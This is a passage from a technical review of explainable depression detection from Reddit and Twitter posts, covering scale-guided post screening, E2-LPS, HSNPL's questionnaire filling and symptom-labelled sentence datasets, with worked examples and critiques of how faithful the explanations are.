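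*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that later systems have built on. (This is not the team behind DKDD.) A Reddit user often has hundreds or thousands of posts, most of them unrelated to depression. Running a large model such as BERT on all of them every time the user writes something new would take too long.

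### From 21 items to 16 posts

Zhang and colleagues condensed the four graded statements in each of the 21 BDI-II items into a one-sentence template, such as "I feel sad" for Sadness and "I always cry" for Crying. They added three direct statements: "I feel depressed", "I am diagnosed with depression" and "I am treating my depression".

A pretrained sentence encoder turns each post and each template into a vector, and a program computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

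similarity = (p · s) / (‖p‖ ‖s‖)

Here p is the post's vector, s is the template's, and ‖p‖ and ‖s‖ are their lengths. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the post "Awake till four again, third week running" has the vector (2, 1, 2) and the sleep template has (0, 3, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up gives 0 + 3 + 8 = 11. The lengths are 3 and 5, so the similarity is 11/15 = 0.73. The table adds a second invented post, with the vector (1, 2, 2), and two more templates:

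| Post | Changes in sleeping pattern (0, 3, 4) | Tiredness (2, 2, −1) | Sadness (−2, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake till four again, third week running | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| My sleeping pattern is finally back to normal | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Zhang and colleagues call a post's highest similarity to any template its risk, and they call that template the diagnostic basis. Both posts have the sleep template as their basis, but the post by the writer who has recovered gets the higher risk. Real encoders could easily produce the same result, because the second post shares the words "sleeping pattern" with the template and because a return to normal is literally a change in sleeping pattern.

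The 16 posts with the highest risk go to the classifier, a hierarchical attention network called HAN-BERT. It encodes each post with BERT, then uses a transformer to relate the posts to one another and account for their order.

The classifier receives only the text of the posts, not the similarities or item names. The diagnostic basis therefore explains why a post passed the screening, but not why the classifier labelled the user depressed. If a post matched "Crying" and also mentions a psychiatrist, the classifier may have relied on that mention. Control users also get diagnostic bases, just as they get top tweets from MDHAN.

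### Results on eRisk2017

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on eRisk2017, a dataset from the eRisk lab's first year. The lab ran a pilot task that year on early detection of depression, which Losada, Crestani and Parapar describe in their overview. The dataset has 137 users who disclosed a diagnosis and 755 controls, with the anchor posts removed. The controls were active in Reddit's depression forum but did not have depression, so discussing the illness is a weaker clue than in the Shen data.

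| Model | Posts it uses | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | All | 60.2 |
| Word counts, topics, word categories and emoticons | All | 63.0 |
| Hierarchical network with GRUs, modelled on MDHAN | Latest 1,000 | 61.7 |
| HAN-BERT | Latest 16 | 43.2 |
| HAN-BERT | 16 chosen by clustering | 62.5 |
| HAN-BERT | 16 closest to the templates | 70.3 |

The template method beats the best baseline by 7.3 points. The comparison among the three HAN-BERT rows is more informative, because those models use the same network and differ only in how they select posts. Selecting posts by template works clearly better than selecting them by clustering or taking the latest ones. Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times and report the best run, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

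In early detection, posts arrive one at a time, and the system cannot withdraw an alert. Zhang and colleagues keep a queue of 16 posts. When the queue is full, a new post replaces the lowest-risk post only if its own risk is higher. The classifier computes a new prediction only when a post enters the queue.

The classifier therefore had to run for only 10.41% of posts. Processing the test set took about 22 minutes, compared with five and a half hours for the network modelled on MDHAN. F1 was 60.3%, compared with 40.7% for the best competitor. Zhang and colleagues say that the other models raised many more false alarms because a single gloomy post could trigger one.

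A post leaves the queue only when riskier ones displace it, so 16 strong matches from a bad winter three years ago can stay there indefinitely. Keeping old posts may help predict whether someone has ever disclosed a diagnosis, but it doesn't fit the DSM's two-week window. In a separate analysis, the researchers ran the classifier on successive 14-day blocks of one user's posts. The score rose and fell, consistent with the user's description of depression coming in waves.

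### Three statements or 21 symptoms

If the screening works because of symptoms, the 21 BDI-II templates should do much better than the three direct statements. Zhang and colleagues tested each set separately and both together. They trained the classifier on one Reddit dataset and tested it on another, covering all six train-test pairs of three datasets.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed user a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Random guessing gives 50%. The table also shows F1 for models trained and tested on the same dataset, using a smaller BERT and 64 posts per user. In Topic-Restricted, people count as depressed if they started a thread in the depression forum. RSDD, from *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, is the dataset without depression terms.

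| Templates | Average AUC across datasets | F1 on Topic-Restricted | F1 on RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct statements | 79.0 | 77.1 | 65.4 |
| 21 BDI-II items | 79.1 | 78.9 | 60.1 |
| All 24 | 79.8 | 77.1 | 61.1 |

The 21 items did no better on average than three sentences about being depressed, diagnosed or in treatment. Adding the items to those sentences raised the average AUC by 0.8 points, with gains of 0.8 to 2.1 points in five of the six combinations and a loss of 2.5 in the other. Symptom content may therefore improve prediction, but only slightly. The best baseline averaged 72.4, so most of the improvement over it comes from the three sentences and the stronger network.

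The RSDD result is the most surprising. The dataset also excludes all posts from mental health forums, so symptoms should matter more there, yet the direct statements beat the BDI-II items by 5.3 points.

One possible explanation is that both sets of templates mainly pick out posts that express a negative mood. In the posts the method selected from depressed users, 1.12% of words expressed negative emotions, compared with 0.74% in the same users' other posts and 0.79% in the controls' posts. "I feel depressed" may be similar enough to most unhappy posts for the method to find them without a list of symptoms.

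The choice of questionnaire also made only a modest difference. On eRisk2017, F1 was 70.3% with the BDI-II and between 67.2% and 68.0% with the PHQ-9 or either of two other scales. Combining three scales raised it to 72.1%. The classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the symptom names in its explanations are correct, although they may be.

### "Sadness" and a film

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced each BDI-II item to one sentence because their encoder had difficulty distinguishing the item's severity levels. For example, "I feel sad much of the time" scores 1 and "I am sad all the time" scores 2, but the two sentences have nearly the same words and subject. With a single template per item, the method can only identify an item, and can't fill in the questionnaire or calculate a total score.

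Zhang and colleagues illustrate the explanations with four of the 16 posts selected for one depressed user. In a cheerful post about films and television, the user recalls "crying at the end of Breakfast at Tiffanys" and being laughed at for it. The three closest templates were Sadness, Crying and Depressed Mood. The researchers call the match with Sadness unreasonable and blame the limits of sentence encoders, such as insensitivity to negation.

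Negation can't fully explain this match, because the user did cry. The BDI-II item measures whether someone cries more than they used to, and crying at a sad film doesn't show that. An encoder that handled "not" perfectly would probably still match this post to Crying.

The classifier gave the film post an attention weight of 0.021, about a third of the average for 16 posts, so the attention layer may have partly corrected the screening's mistake. The post with the highest weight, 0.202, was about taking antidepressants for the first time. Its closest templates were Treatment and Diagnosis, which are direct statements rather than symptoms. Changes in Appetite came third, although the quoted post doesn't mention food. Zhang and colleagues advise checking each diagnostic basis before relying on it.

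Later work measured how often such matches are right. In a 2025 eRisk task, systems ranked 17.5 million Reddit sentences by their relevance to each BDI-II item. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a run named "sbert", after a family of sentence encoders, averaged 7.4 relevant sentences in its top ten when two of three assessors had to agree, and 4.2 when all three did. But the assessors also counted positive statements as relevant, so "I feel quite happy lately" was a correct result for Sadness because it conveys the writer's state on that item.

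Results are much worse when a system has to find symptoms in one person's history. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) tested three similarity-based methods on 20 Reddit users, using sentences that annotators had labelled for BDI-II symptoms. The methods retrieved between 123 and 147 posts per user, and only 9 or 10% of these contained a sentence labelled as showing a symptom. With random selection, the share would have been about 4%, since 441 of the 10,418 posts contained such a sentence. One mistaken match was a message assuring somebody else that they were not worthless.

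The true precision may be higher, because annotators labelled only some of the sentences, and the top 16 posts are probably better matches than the top 140. When Manduru and Domeniconi instead had a language model extract first-person statements of a symptom, precision rose to 17%. *Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (2026) keeps the similarity search but rewrites the questionnaire items to sound more like social media posts, with examples for each level of severity.

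### Estimating severity from similar sentences

In an earlier paper, *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation*, Pérez, Warikoo and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the severity levels by comparing users' sentences with other people's sentences instead of with the questionnaire. They used eRisk data from Reddit users who had completed the BDI-II. They had also found the four statements for each item too similar to work well as search queries.

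Annotators therefore looked for real sentences in which people described each symptom in themselves. Pérez and colleagues found candidates for them by searching for sentences similar to the BDI-II statements. Only about one in six candidates was a first-person description of the symptom, compared with 4% for keyword search. The researchers then labeled each sentence with its writer's answer to that questionnaire item. If someone scored 3 for loss of pleasure, their sentences about it were labeled 3.

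To assess a new user, the system finds labelled sentences similar to the user's own and chooses the answer to each item by a vote among their labels. It can show a clinician both the user's sentences and the labelled ones. But each label comes from the writer's questionnaire answers, so it may not match what the sentence expresses. One example labelled with a severity of 2 for sleep begins "Always had trouble sleeping, no big deal", though the writer then adds that the problem has got worse.

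The system classified 50% of users correctly into four severity categories on the 2020 data and 51% on the 2021 data. The best earlier systems reached 37% and 41%. But 34 of the 80 users in the 2021 data were in the "severe" category, so labeling everyone severe would have been correct for 42.5%.

The answers to individual items were less accurate. The same version of the system chose the correct answer 35% of the time in 2020 and 28% in 2021. Picking one of the four answers at random would be correct 25% of the time. The system can get the category right despite many wrong answers because errors can cancel out in the total. For example, if it scores sleep 3 instead of 1 and guilt 0 instead of 2, the total is correct but both item scores are wrong.

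Pérez and colleagues had tuned the system to get the overall category right. When they instead used the test data to choose the best settings for individual answers, accuracy on the items rose to 42% in 2020, but the system put only 24% of users in the correct category.

### Training the screening with the classifier

Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the sentence encoder fixed, so if the encoder keeps selecting film posts, the classifier's errors can't correct it. *End-to-End Learnable Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Depression Detection* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2025) presents E2-LPS, which trains the encoder and the classifier together. E2-LPS uses the same 24 templates but keeps the top 12.5% of a user's posts instead of a fixed number, or 50 posts for someone with 400.

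The difficulty is that neural networks learn by making small changes to their numbers and following the effect on the error. Selection is all or nothing. Raising a post's similarity from 0.40 to 0.41 usually has no effect on whether it gets in, so training has nothing to follow. E2-LPS gets around this with a straight-through estimator:

m = r + (m′ − r̄)

Here r is the post's highest similarity to any template, m′ is 1 if the post passes the screening and 0 if it does not, and r̄ is a copy of r that training treats as a constant. The classifier multiplies each post's attention by m. For a post that passes with r = 0.62, m = 0.62 + (1 − 0.62) = 1, so its attention is unchanged. Because m′ and r̄ are constants during training, the derivative of m with respect to r is 1, so training can raise or lower the similarity to reduce the classifier's errors.

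These are the F1 scores for models trained and tested on the same dataset, all of it from Reddit:

| Method | eRisk2017 | eRisk2018 | SMHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.692 | 0.654 | 0.778 |
| Best other method | 0.699 | 0.641 | 0.779 |
| E2-LPS | 0.714 | 0.683 | 0.797 |
| E2-LPS with fixed screening | 0.652 | 0.631 | 0.751 |
| E2-LPS with learned vectors in place of the items | 0.640 | 0.634 | 0.693 |

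E2-LPS has the highest score on each dataset. Its lead on eRisk2017 is small. The test set has only 52 depressed users, so one or two more correct detections would account for the difference. Using fixed instead of learned screening lowers F1 by about 0.05, but this drop overstates the benefit of learning, because E2-LPS with fixed screening does worse than Zhang and colleagues' method, which also uses fixed screening. Part of the gain from learning therefore makes up for a weaker starting point.

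Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify users from the posts each method selected. The posts from E2-LPS led to a higher F1 in all eight comparisons, by 0.011 to 0.043. Since the model was the same each time, E2-LPS seems to select posts that are more useful for predicting the label.

Replacing the questionnaire items with vectors learned from scratch lowered F1 by 0.049 to 0.104. This is better evidence that the templates help than anything in the 2022 comparison. But it doesn't show that the symptoms are responsible, because removing the items also removed the three direct statements, which had done nearly as well on their own.

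A related system from the same group won the 2025 eRisk task on early detection, in which systems followed whole Reddit discussions. The system, described in *HIT-SCIR@eRisk2025* (Zi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combined learnable screening with a queue of risky posts similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used. The training data lacked other people's replies, so the researchers had a language model invent comments and summarise them.

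Their best run raised an alert only after three high-risk predictions in a row and achieved an F1 of 0.85, ahead of 0.79 for the next team. It found 94% of the 102 depressed users, and 77% of its alerts were correct. The result shows that the whole system works well on these labels, but it is weak evidence for the value of the questionnaire items, since the winning run also had a new encoder, a version of BERT trained on mental health text and the simulated replies.

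### Whether the items keep their meaning

E2-LPS is trained only to predict whether a user is labeled depressed, so training doesn't reward keeping posts about food similar to the template "I have changes in my appetite". If posts about therapy help predict the label, training can make them more similar to any template that gets them selected.

The formula could cause training to strengthen a wrong match. A post's risk is its similarity to the single closest template, so training acts directly on that similarity alone. Suppose a post about new tablets has a similarity of 0.51 to Changes in Appetite and 0.49 to Treatment. If such posts help the classifier, training raises the 0.51, perhaps to 0.66, and affects the 0.49 only indirectly. The screening then selects the post more reliably, but the explanation still gives the wrong template, now with a higher similarity. Such a mismatch is realistic,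 given that Changes in Appetite was among the three closest templates for the real post about antidepressants.

For each of 133 depressed users, Wang and colleagues had two psychiatrists compare the top post from E2-LPS with the top post from Zhang and colleagues' method. The psychiatrists, who didn't know which method had selected which post, found the E2-LPS post more relevant to depression in 74 cases and the other post more relevant in 10, with 49 ties. The counts were almost the same when they judged which post was more useful for assessing the person. They did not judge whether each post matched the right questionnaire item.

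The published examples suggest that the learned screening may favour posts that predict the label over posts that describe symptoms. For one of the two users, both of the top posts from E2-LPS are about medication, and one reports that thoughts of self-harm have mostly gone and anxiety has eased. For the same user, the older method chose an irrelevant post about quitting smoking and nail-biting, and another about withdrawing to a bedroom for hours when things are at their worst. This last post comes closer to describing a symptom than the medication posts do, but the medication posts may predict the label better because the dataset identifies depressed users by their statements about a diagnosis.

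Two users are too few to establish a trend, and the drift may be slight if training changes the encoder only a little. Researchers could measure it with the labelled sentences that Manduru and Domeniconi used. They would find the closest template to each sentence before and after training, and count how often it matches the symptom the annotators found. If "can't face food" matched Changes in Appetite before training and Treatment afterwards, training would have improved the screening's predictions by breaking the link to the questionnaire.

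## HSNPL: the charge that explanations stay linguistic, and its proposed remedy

Chen and colleagues argue that four earlier works explain depression only at the linguistic level and don't connect what people write with psychological symptoms. The four are MDHAN, Han and colleagues' classifier, DKDD, and the scale-guided method that selects posts resembling questionnaire items. Chen and colleagues make this argument in one sentence of their review of earlier research, and they don't define either level.

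Their own system, HSNPL (Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning), has a language model fill in Zung's Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS) for each Twitter user. A clinician could then read that a user often feels down-hearted, instead of looking at a tweet shaded dark red.

### The charge, system by system

The four systems differ a lot in whether their explanations name words and posts or name symptoms. This distinction is more useful than calling an explanation linguistic because a program produces it by processing text, since that description fits the explanations of every text classifier, including HSNPL's.

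The charge fits MDHAN. *Explainable Depression Detection with Multi-Modalities Using a Hybrid Deep Learning Model* feeds the classifier counts of symptom mentions, but the explanation shows only highlighted words and tweets.

Whether the charge applies to Han and colleagues' classifier depends on what "psychological" means. If anything about the mind counts, a metaphor mapping such as LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE is at least intended to qualify. But the mapping doesn't name a symptom, so the charge holds if a psychological explanation has to name one.

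DKDD is harder to classify as giving linguistic or psychological explanations. Iowa State University's article gives hopelessness, divorce and job loss as examples of what it looks for. Hopelessness is at least close to a symptom, but divorce is neither a symptom nor a feature of language, so it fits neither category. A stronger objection is that a concept can appear in someone's posts without applying to that person.

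The scale-guided method has the best defence against this charge. Most of the templates it matches with posts come from the BDI-II. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from DKDD's) designed it to give "personalized, symptom-based explanations" like those of a psychiatrist. They chose similarity matching because they thought there were too few posts with symptom labels to train a reliable symptom classifier. Their explanations name symptoms, so the charge as stated is wrong about them. A fair criticism would be that the symptoms named are often incorrect, as when a cheerful post about a film matched Sadness, and that they don't show what influenced the prediction.

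*What Symptoms and How Long?* makes a similar charge with a clearer standard. It objects that earlier explanations don't match the symptom-based criteria for a clinical diagnosis. Its own model, MSTPNet, is designed to detect both the symptoms and how long they last. Even the scale-guided method falls short of this standard, because a match with Changes in Sleeping Pattern doesn't show whether the person slept badly for two nights or two months.

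That paper also reports that MSTPNet found new symptoms that surveys don't include. This claim needs caution because a pattern in posts can predict a depression label without being a symptom, as sharing a link to a mental health charity does.

Two later systems tie symptoms more closely to particular passages. PsyGAT, the model in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, checks each utterance in an interview transcript for eight kinds of evidence, such as hopelessness or trouble with sleep and fatigue, and is supposed to record one only when the words explicitly support it. *Towards Explainable Depression Detection* (Mahdavinejad, Adibi et al., 2025) matches individual tweets with learned prototypes of symptoms from the PHQ-9 questionnaire. In both cases, a reader can compare the symptom with the words that are supposed to show it.

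### How HSNPL fills in the questionnaire

HSNPL turns each of the 20 SDS statements into a sentence with a missing adverb, such as "I ... feel down-hearted and blue". A language model then fills the gap with "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always", based on the user's posts.

Suppose the model gives these adverbs probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25 for a user. "Often" is the most probable, so the user gets 3 points out of 4 for feeling down-hearted. If "often" is also the most probable for feeling hopeful about the future, the user gets 2 points, because the ten healthy statements on the SDS are scored in reverse.

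This has advantages over a highlighted tweet. Each answer is a plain statement about the person and includes a frequency, which neither a concept such as "insomnia" nor a match with a BDI-II item provides. A clinician who knows the SDS would understand each answer immediately.

But the model has to choose an adverb for every statement, even when the posts contain nothing relevant. The SDS asks about constipation, for example, which few people discuss on Twitter. With no option for "not mentioned", the answer might reflect the general mood of the posts, or whichever adverb the language model usually rates most likely in such a sentence. Researchers could check for the second problem by giving the model the 20 sentences without any posts. If it still chose "rarely" for constipation, that answer would not be evidence of any user's symptoms.

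Chen and colleagues don't name the language model or explain whether they trained its prompts on the depression labels. Such training could greatly change what the answers mean. Without it, the model would have to rely on the ordinary meanings of "rarely" and "always". But if it were trained to give different answers for depressed users and controls, it could learn to use "rarely" for one group and "often" for the other, whatever the statement was about.

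The system then adds the answers to a heterogeneous graph, meaning one with different kinds of nodes, which also contains the user's posts, topics and behaviour. Two attention mechanisms weight the connections between these kinds of information. Another part of the system works on subgraphs, or smaller pieces of the graph, and models how users and groups interact. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related things similar vectors and unrelated things different ones.

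Like MDHAN's map, the SDS answers show only part of what the classifier uses, so two people with identical answers could get opposite labels.

With the anchor posts deleted, removing the questionnaire prompts lowers HSNPL's F1 from 0.950 to 0.922.

The comparison shows that the prompts help, but not that the SDS is the reason. Removing them also removes everything else the language model had picked up from the posts. As with PSAT, a useful control would replace the questionnaire with unrelated statements, such as "I ... enjoy watching football".

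### Twenty answers become four numbers

HSNPL groups the 20 SDS answers by adverb and passes four sums of points to the rest of the network, one each for "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". These answers are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points respectively for a symptom statement such as "I feel down-hearted and blue", and the order is reversed for a healthy statement.

The paper doesn't examine what this step does to the information, but a few simple answer sheets show it. The healthiest possible person answers "rarely" to the ten symptom statements and "always" to the ten healthy ones. The most depressed possible person does the reverse. The table also includes two less extreme people:

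| Symptom statements | Healthy statements | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always | SDS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Always | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Always | Rarely | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Sometimes | Often | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Often | Sometimes | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The four sums always add up to the SDS total, so a network that receives them unchanged can distinguish a total of 20 from one of 80. It can't if the software normalises them to a distribution in the usual way, by dividing each sum by the total. The paper gives no formula for this step. With that method, both extreme people get (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), and both of the others get (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

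Dividing by the total removes the total score, which is what the SDS is designed to produce. *Towards More Efficient Depression Risk Recognition via Gait* (2023), a study of how people walk, uses the scale in the usual way. It counts people as at risk if they score above 58 on the SDS and above 8 on the PHQ-9, while its controls must score below 47 and below 2. SDS totals of 20 and 80 fall on opposite sides of these limits, but their normalised numbers are the same.

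Real answer sheets are less symmetrical than these, so the normalised numbers would usually differ between people and could still help predict a label, but they wouldn't measure severity reliably. This problem does not arise if HSNPL uses the raw sums instead.

The loss of the individual items does not depend on normalising. Take one user who is always tired for no reason and rarely has crying spells, and another who rarely gets tired but always has crying spells. If they give the same answers to the other 18 statements, their four sums are identical:

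| | Tired for no reason | Crying spells | Added to "rarely" | Added to "always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | Always | Rarely | 1 | 4 |
| User B | Rarely | Always | 1 | 4 |

The same is true for any two symptom statements, and for any two healthy ones. Four possible answers to each of 20 statements give about 1.1 trillion different answer sheets, but these produce at most 81,796 different sets of sums, because the sums depend only on how many symptom statements and how many healthy statements received each adverb.

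HSNPL can still show a clinician all 20 answers, since the language model produces them before they are added up. But an explanation such as "depressed because this person is always tired" could not be faithful to how the classifier uses the questionnaire, because swapping the answers about tiredness and crying would leave its input from the SDS unchanged. The network might detect tiredness in the posts, which are also in the graph, but then the questionnaire answer would not explain the prediction.

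Giving the network 20 numbers in a fixed order would avoid this. PsyGAT similarly gives each of its eight kinds of evidence its own place in the list of numbers for an utterance. Researchers can therefore change the number for hopelessness without changing the one for sleep and fatigue, and check the effect on the output.

### Depressed users who "rarely" feel down

Chen and colleagues also count how many users in each group received each answer, for five of the 20 statements. The purpose is to show that the answers distinguish depressed users from the others, and they do. But the answers run the wrong way. These are the most striking counts for "I feel down-hearted and blue":

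| Group | Most common answer | Users with this answer | Users in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Rarely | 2,239 | 2,522 | 89% |
| Not depressed | Often | 2,386 | 2,763 | 86% |

Read literally, this means that nearly nine in ten depressed users rarely feel down, while most controls often do. All five statements in the table have the same problem, which the paper doesn't comment on.

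The labels of the two groups are probably not swapped, because the counts in each row add up to the size of the group named there. If they were swapped, the row labeled as depressed users would add up to 2,763 instead of 2,522.

More likely, the column headings are in reverse order. Reading "rarely" as "always", "sometimes" as "often" and so on would give the expected result for all five statements. The table would then also agree with the paper's case study, where individual users' answers run in the expected direction. The counts come from the July 2024 preprint. The headings may be different in the journal version, which Chen and colleagues published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025.

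If only the printed headings are wrong, the mistake doesn't affect the classifier. If the software itself had the adverbs in reverse order, each answer worth s points would score 5 − s, and a person with a true SDS total of T would get 100 − T. Someone with a total of 72 would get 28, so users with the most severe symptoms would appear to have the mildest.

The headings may also be correct, and the language model may really have answered this way, perhaps because training had turned the adverbs into codes. The case study is evidence against this, but neither the counts nor the F1 score can rule it out.

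### Why a high F1 doesn't settle it

During training, the classifier can learn which patterns of answers go with depression, whatever the answers are called. Renaming "rarely" as "always" throughout would change the meaning of every explanation but none of the predictions. The result of 0.950 therefore fits the printed headings and the reversed ones equally well.

The counts for tiredness are an even clearer example. Suppose a program uses only the statement about getting tired, and labels a user depressed whenever the answer is "rarely" or "sometimes". The paper doesn't report such a test, but its counts imply that the program would have an F1 of 0.956, slightly above the full system's 0.950, and would mislabel roughly 220 of the 5,285 users.

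The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.956 covers every user in the table, while researchers normally test a trained network only on held-out users. Even so, one answer from a 20-item questionnaire seems to separate the groups about as well as the entire network. The program's F1 would be 0.956 whether it detected depression by the absence of tiredness (with the headings as printed) or by frequent tiredness (with the headings reversed).

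It is surprising that a single symptom predicts the label so well. Many people are tired without being depressed, and most people with depression don't tweet about their energy levels every week. A score this high suggests that much of the information the tiredness answer contains about the label has little to do with tiredness.

The language model may classify the user as depressed or not overall, and then answer all the statements to match. Psychologists call a similar tendency in human raters the halo effect. A user who often tweets about therapy might then get "always" for tiredness, crying and constipation alike, and the 20 answers would reflect one overall judgment rather than 20 separate findings. Alternatively, training on the labels may have produced the separation. If that training included the users in the table, the answers would partly repeat their labels.

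Even with the headings reversed, the answers seem too extreme to be accurate, because they would mean that 89% of the depressed users always felt down-hearted. Farruque and colleagues reviewed users from this dataset and judged only about 20% of them to be genuine candidates for ongoing depression. Some of the others may well have been unhappy without being depressed, but it is much less likely that nearly all of them felt down-hearted all the time.

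In Chen and colleagues' case study, the depressed user shares links about bereavement but doesn't describe any symptoms of their own. The user may be grieving, work for a hospice, or have a friend whose father has just died. The language model can fill in the SDS in any of these cases, and the completed form would look as authoritative as one based on a detailed account of the user's sleep and appetite.

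### How well language models recognise symptoms

Testing the answers directly would require information about the users' symptoms, which the Twitter dataset doesn't include. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) ran a more modest test in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, asking eight language models whether single sentences from Reddit contained first-person evidence of each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms. They mention HSNPL among earlier work on symptoms but don't test it.

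The models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, did poorly when given only each symptom's name and definition, with weighted F1 ranging from 0.227 to 0.296. The best-performing small model, Gemma 3 4B, had an F1 of 0.455 for sadness, 0.462 for tiredness and zero for loss of energy. The words people use for tiredness and loss of energy overlap so much that even human-readable guidelines did not help the model tell them apart.

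Gemma performed worse when given examples. With up to 15 positive and 15 negative examples per symptom, it found 101 of the 122 symptoms in the test sentences but also gave 1,708 false positives, so fewer than 6% of its positive answers were correct. Many of the difficult sentences described a different symptom, or one that was past or hypothetical. "I had awful insomnia in 2014", for example, would be difficult because the symptom is in the past.

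Gemma's weighted F1 rose to 0.389, the highest score in the comparison, when a larger model turned the labelled examples into short written guidelines on what counts as evidence for each symptom. The results also depend on the dataset. On a different collection of Reddit sentences, Gemma averaged 0.594 across depression symptoms with definitions alone and 0.598 with the guidelines.

HSNPL can't be compared directly with Bao and colleagues' work because the tasks differ. HSNPL assesses a user's history instead of one sentence, so errors on individual posts might average out. But it has to estimate how often a symptom occurs, while Bao and colleagues asked only whether it was present. Their results still make it hard to believe that a language model filling in the SDS could recognise tiredness almost perfectly, and more plausible that HSNPL's answers separate the groups for some other reason.

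A proper test would need people who have agreed to share their posts and have filled in the SDS themselves. Researchers could then compare HSNPL's 20 answers with each person's own, item by item. They should do this separately for people with and without depression. Depressed people tend to score higher on every item, so in a mixed group, a model that gave every depressed user the same high scores would seem to do well on each one.

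Suppose two depressed people both have an SDS total of 62. One sleeps well but can't eat, and the other eats normally but lies awake every night. HSNPL would be recognising symptoms if, across pairs like this, it matched each problem to the right person more often than chance. But it could answer "always" for both problems in both people and still label them correctly and reach an F1 of 0.950 on everyone else.

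## Symptom labels and written explanations

HSNPL's answers about tiredness and crying are hard to check because nobody recorded which of its Twitter users were tired or cried. Other researchers have people label the symptoms in sentences, train models to predict the labels, and test the models on sentences held back from training. Naming the wrong symptom then counts as an error, even if the writer is depressed.

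### PsySym and BDI-Sen

Two datasets of Reddit sentences recur in this work. *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented PsySym, which covers depression and six other disorders. The same team developed the scale-guided screening of posts. *BDI-Sen* (Pérez, Parapar and colleagues, 2023) covers all the BDI-II symptoms. *The Role of Gender* (Gierschmann, 2024), a thesis on gender bias in BDI-Sen, gives many of the details about that dataset.

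| | PsySym | BDI-Sen |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 38, mainly from the DSM-5 | 21, from the BDI-II |
| Sentences | 8,554 annotated | 550 with a symptom, 1,295 without |
| Annotators | 31 trained volunteers, including psychiatrists | A psychologist, a speech therapist and a PhD student |
| Most common symptom | Anxious mood (1,764 labels) | Sadness (154 sentences) |
| Rarest symptom | Avoiding stimuli (78 labels) | Loss of interest in sex (3 sentences) |

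Zhang and colleagues chose sentences for PsySym by their similarity to symptom descriptions, partly because annotators rarely agreed on unusual wordings. The dataset therefore favours typical statements, such as "I have begun to have suicidal ideation again". A model that does well on PsySym may still miss people who describe their symptoms indirectly.

BDI-Sen's symptom sentences come from only 20 people. Gierschmann points out that the original split can put the same person's sentences in both the training and test data, so a model may benefit from having seen that person's style in training.

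Labels can also be wrong. *SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on PRIMATE, one of the datasets used to test PSAT, in which a mental health professional relabelled some of its posts. The new labels agreed with the old ones only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *SynSym* also lists PsySym among the datasets labelled by non-experts, although psychiatrists were involved in labelling it.

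### Relevant or present

PsySym's annotators judged whether each sentence was relevant to a symptom, and then whether the symptom was present. "I don't have panic attack" is relevant to panic attacks, but the writer denies having them. When judging presence, the annotators labeled both denials and doubtful cases "uncertain".

Three people annotated each sentence. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 for relevance but only 0.25 for presence. They chose "uncertain" 13.75% of the time. At that rate, a kappa of 0.25 means that when one annotator chose it, a second would do the same only about 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguous wording, missing context and differences in how annotators understood the sentences. They trained their model to predict the share of annotators who would choose "uncertain" rather than a yes or no.

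Their system then gives each post a score for each symptom:

score = relevance × presence × subject

Relevance and presence are probabilities from two models. Subject is 0.9 if the post seems to be about the writer and 0.1 if it seems to be about someone else. A program decides this by checking whether first-person words are at least as frequent as mentions of other people. With invented probabilities, the four posts about insomnia might score as follows:

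| Post | Relevance | Presence | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia again, fourth night this week | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| No insomnia since I changed shifts | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| My sister's insomnia is wearing us all out | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| I had awful insomnia in 2014 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The explanation lists a symptom if its score is above 0.5. The system handles the denial correctly, which concept matching alone could not do. But it would probably attribute the sister's insomnia to the writer, because "my" and "us" outnumber "sister". The explanation also lists the episode from 2014, because the scheme has no separate category for past symptoms.

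Zhang and colleagues used these scores to predict whether Reddit users had disclosed a diagnosis. The average F1 across nine disorders was 0.571, or 0.555 without the weights for presence and subject. A model that used BERT's representation of the text averaged 0.515.

The design also makes the explanations more faithful. The classifier receives only 38 symptom scores per post, so the number of followers or a mention of therapy can affect its prediction only through those scores, whereas in MDHAN and HSNPL other information can affect the result without appearing in the explanation. The explanation is still incomplete, because the classifier uses the exact scores while the explanation shows only which ones exceed 0.5. A high score may also partly reflect something other than the symptom.

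### A quotation as the reason

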